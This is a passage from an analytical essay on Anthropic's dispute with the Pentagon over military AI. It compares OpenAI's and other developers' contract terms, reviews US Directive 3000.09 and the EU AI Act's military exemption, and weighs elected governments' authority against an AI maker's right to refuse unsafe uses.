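Michael said in September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. According to Freedom Bunker, he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and complained that its terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. His complaint describes Anthropic's general usage policy better than the terms the company offered the Pentagon, which kept only the two limits.

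Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of the uses the company objected to, but it seriously hurt the company. It could not stop the Pentagon from giving the same work to another company's model, which might be no more reliable.

### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just told staff that he also opposed mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The two companies differed mostly in how they wanted to secure those limits.

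In its published account of the agreement, OpenAI accepts use of its models for "all lawful purposes". The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than a ban written by the company, because the Pentagon can change its own policy. But OpenAI kept some technical control that Anthropic did not have with Claude Gov. It runs the models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems, and its cleared staff can help oversee their use.

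OpenAI argues that keeping its models in the cloud keeps them out of fully autonomous weapons, which would need software on board. This is a useful barrier for a missile that loses its radio link, but it doesn't stop a warning centre or planning staff from using a cloud model over a secure cable. The company's later principles require human judgment over the use of force, but they also allow a model to advise a human commander.

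Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo, and apologised for the memo after it leaked. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) argues that the criticism was accurate, since OpenAI then rewrote its contract to address many of his concerns.

Other developers loosened their rules before this dispute. Google's AI principles ruled out weapons until the company removed that commitment in February 2025. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national-security agencies and their contractors. Llama is also an open-weight model, so Meta would have no technical means of enforcing any condition.

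### What "lawful" allows

A promise to permit only lawful uses depends on what the law forbids, and US law does not ban autonomous weapons. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy whose current version dates from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each target, and a commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release the weapon.

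The directive regulates such weapons mainly through testing and review. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, and that it will stop or request help if it fails to. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who give the first approval.

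Some weapons do not need this senior review, including systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is a serious safeguard, but the department that buys the weapons wrote it and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

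The European Union's AI Act does not limit AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Article 2 excludes them, whether the operator is a ministry or a private company. According to the Act's preamble, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. A system sold for both civilian and military purposes must still comply with the Act in its civilian uses.

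Constantin concludes that a European developer that refused a military use could rely only on its contract. That is right about the AI Act, although armed forces must still obey the laws of war and their own national law. Those laws prohibit deliberately attacking civilians, for example, but they don't specify how accurate a language model must be before a command relies on its advice.

### Elected governments or makers

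The Pentagon's case against company limits has three premises:

1. People whom voters can remove should decide how a country uses force.
2. Voters cannot remove a company's executives.
3. A company that restricts a military product is deciding how the country uses force.

If all three are true, a company should not add its own limits to those in law. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael as saying, more bluntly, that a company that sells AI to the department has to let it do "Department of War things".

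The case for a maker's right to refuse has different premises:

1. The maker knows how its product fails.
2. The product is too unreliable for the proposed use.
3. A failure could kill people who never agreed to the risk.
4. Nobody should have to supply a product for a use they know to be unsafe.

We can test both arguments on a conventional missile that selects its own targets. Suppose a crew fires it toward an area 50 kilometres away, where it searches for enemy rocket launchers and chooses which one to hit. An army wants to use a commercial AI model to make that choice. In its maker's tests, the model selected launchers 97 times out of 100 and civilian trucks the other three. If the army fires 200 missiles, it should expect to hit about six trucks.

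Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternatives. Artillery might kill more civilians, and waiting might let the launchers destroy a town. An elected government should weigh those harms, because it is accountable for the war and the AI's maker is not. This supports the first premise of the Pentagon's argument.

The third premise is weaker. A company that declines to supply its model does not decide whether the army may attack the launchers, since the army can use another model or another weapon. Hegseth himself said he had many vendors to choose from. The premise would be more convincing if only one company could do the job, or if a supplier tried to withdraw its permission during a battle, because a commander has to know before the war which weapons will be available.

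The maker's argument is strongest on technical facts. For example, its engineers may know that the missile's error rate rises from 3% to 20% in snow, which an army that tested it in a desert could miss. But the Pentagon may know better than Anthropic how Claude performs in the Pentagon's systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests.

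A refusal based on unreliability should also end when the model becomes reliable enough. If later tests found only one truck in every 10,000 targets, the maker would need another reason to refuse, such as a moral objection to letting machines kill. Anthropic's limit on surveillance already rests mostly on a reason other than unreliability, because a very accurate surveillance system could be even more dangerous to civil liberties than an inaccurate one.

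A general-purpose AI model can write letters or rank targets, and its maker may not have tested it for ranking targets. This helps to explain why AI companies have usage policies. Raytheon designed the Patriot air-defence system to shoot down aircraft and missiles, and the army agreed to that purpose before the system was built, so it would make little sense for Raytheon to forbid that use after the sale. For a general-purpose model, the usage policy partly replaces the specification that a missile would have had from the start.

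The two arguments are therefore usually compatible. A maker may decline a use before signing the contract, and the government may buy from someone else. Neither argument justifies the government punishing the maker further, or the maker interfering once soldiers depend on the product. If a maker agrees to missile defence, it should give permission in advance so that nobody has to call for approval during an attack.

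The maker's argument is stronger for software that informs a nuclear decision. Without data from a real attack, neither the maker nor the military can show how reliable the software would be. Many of the people a mistake would kill live in other countries and have no vote in the state that launches. But if the maker only refuses, the command may buy from a less careful supplier. The maker could do more good by also giving its test results, including the failures, to the command and the officials who oversee it.
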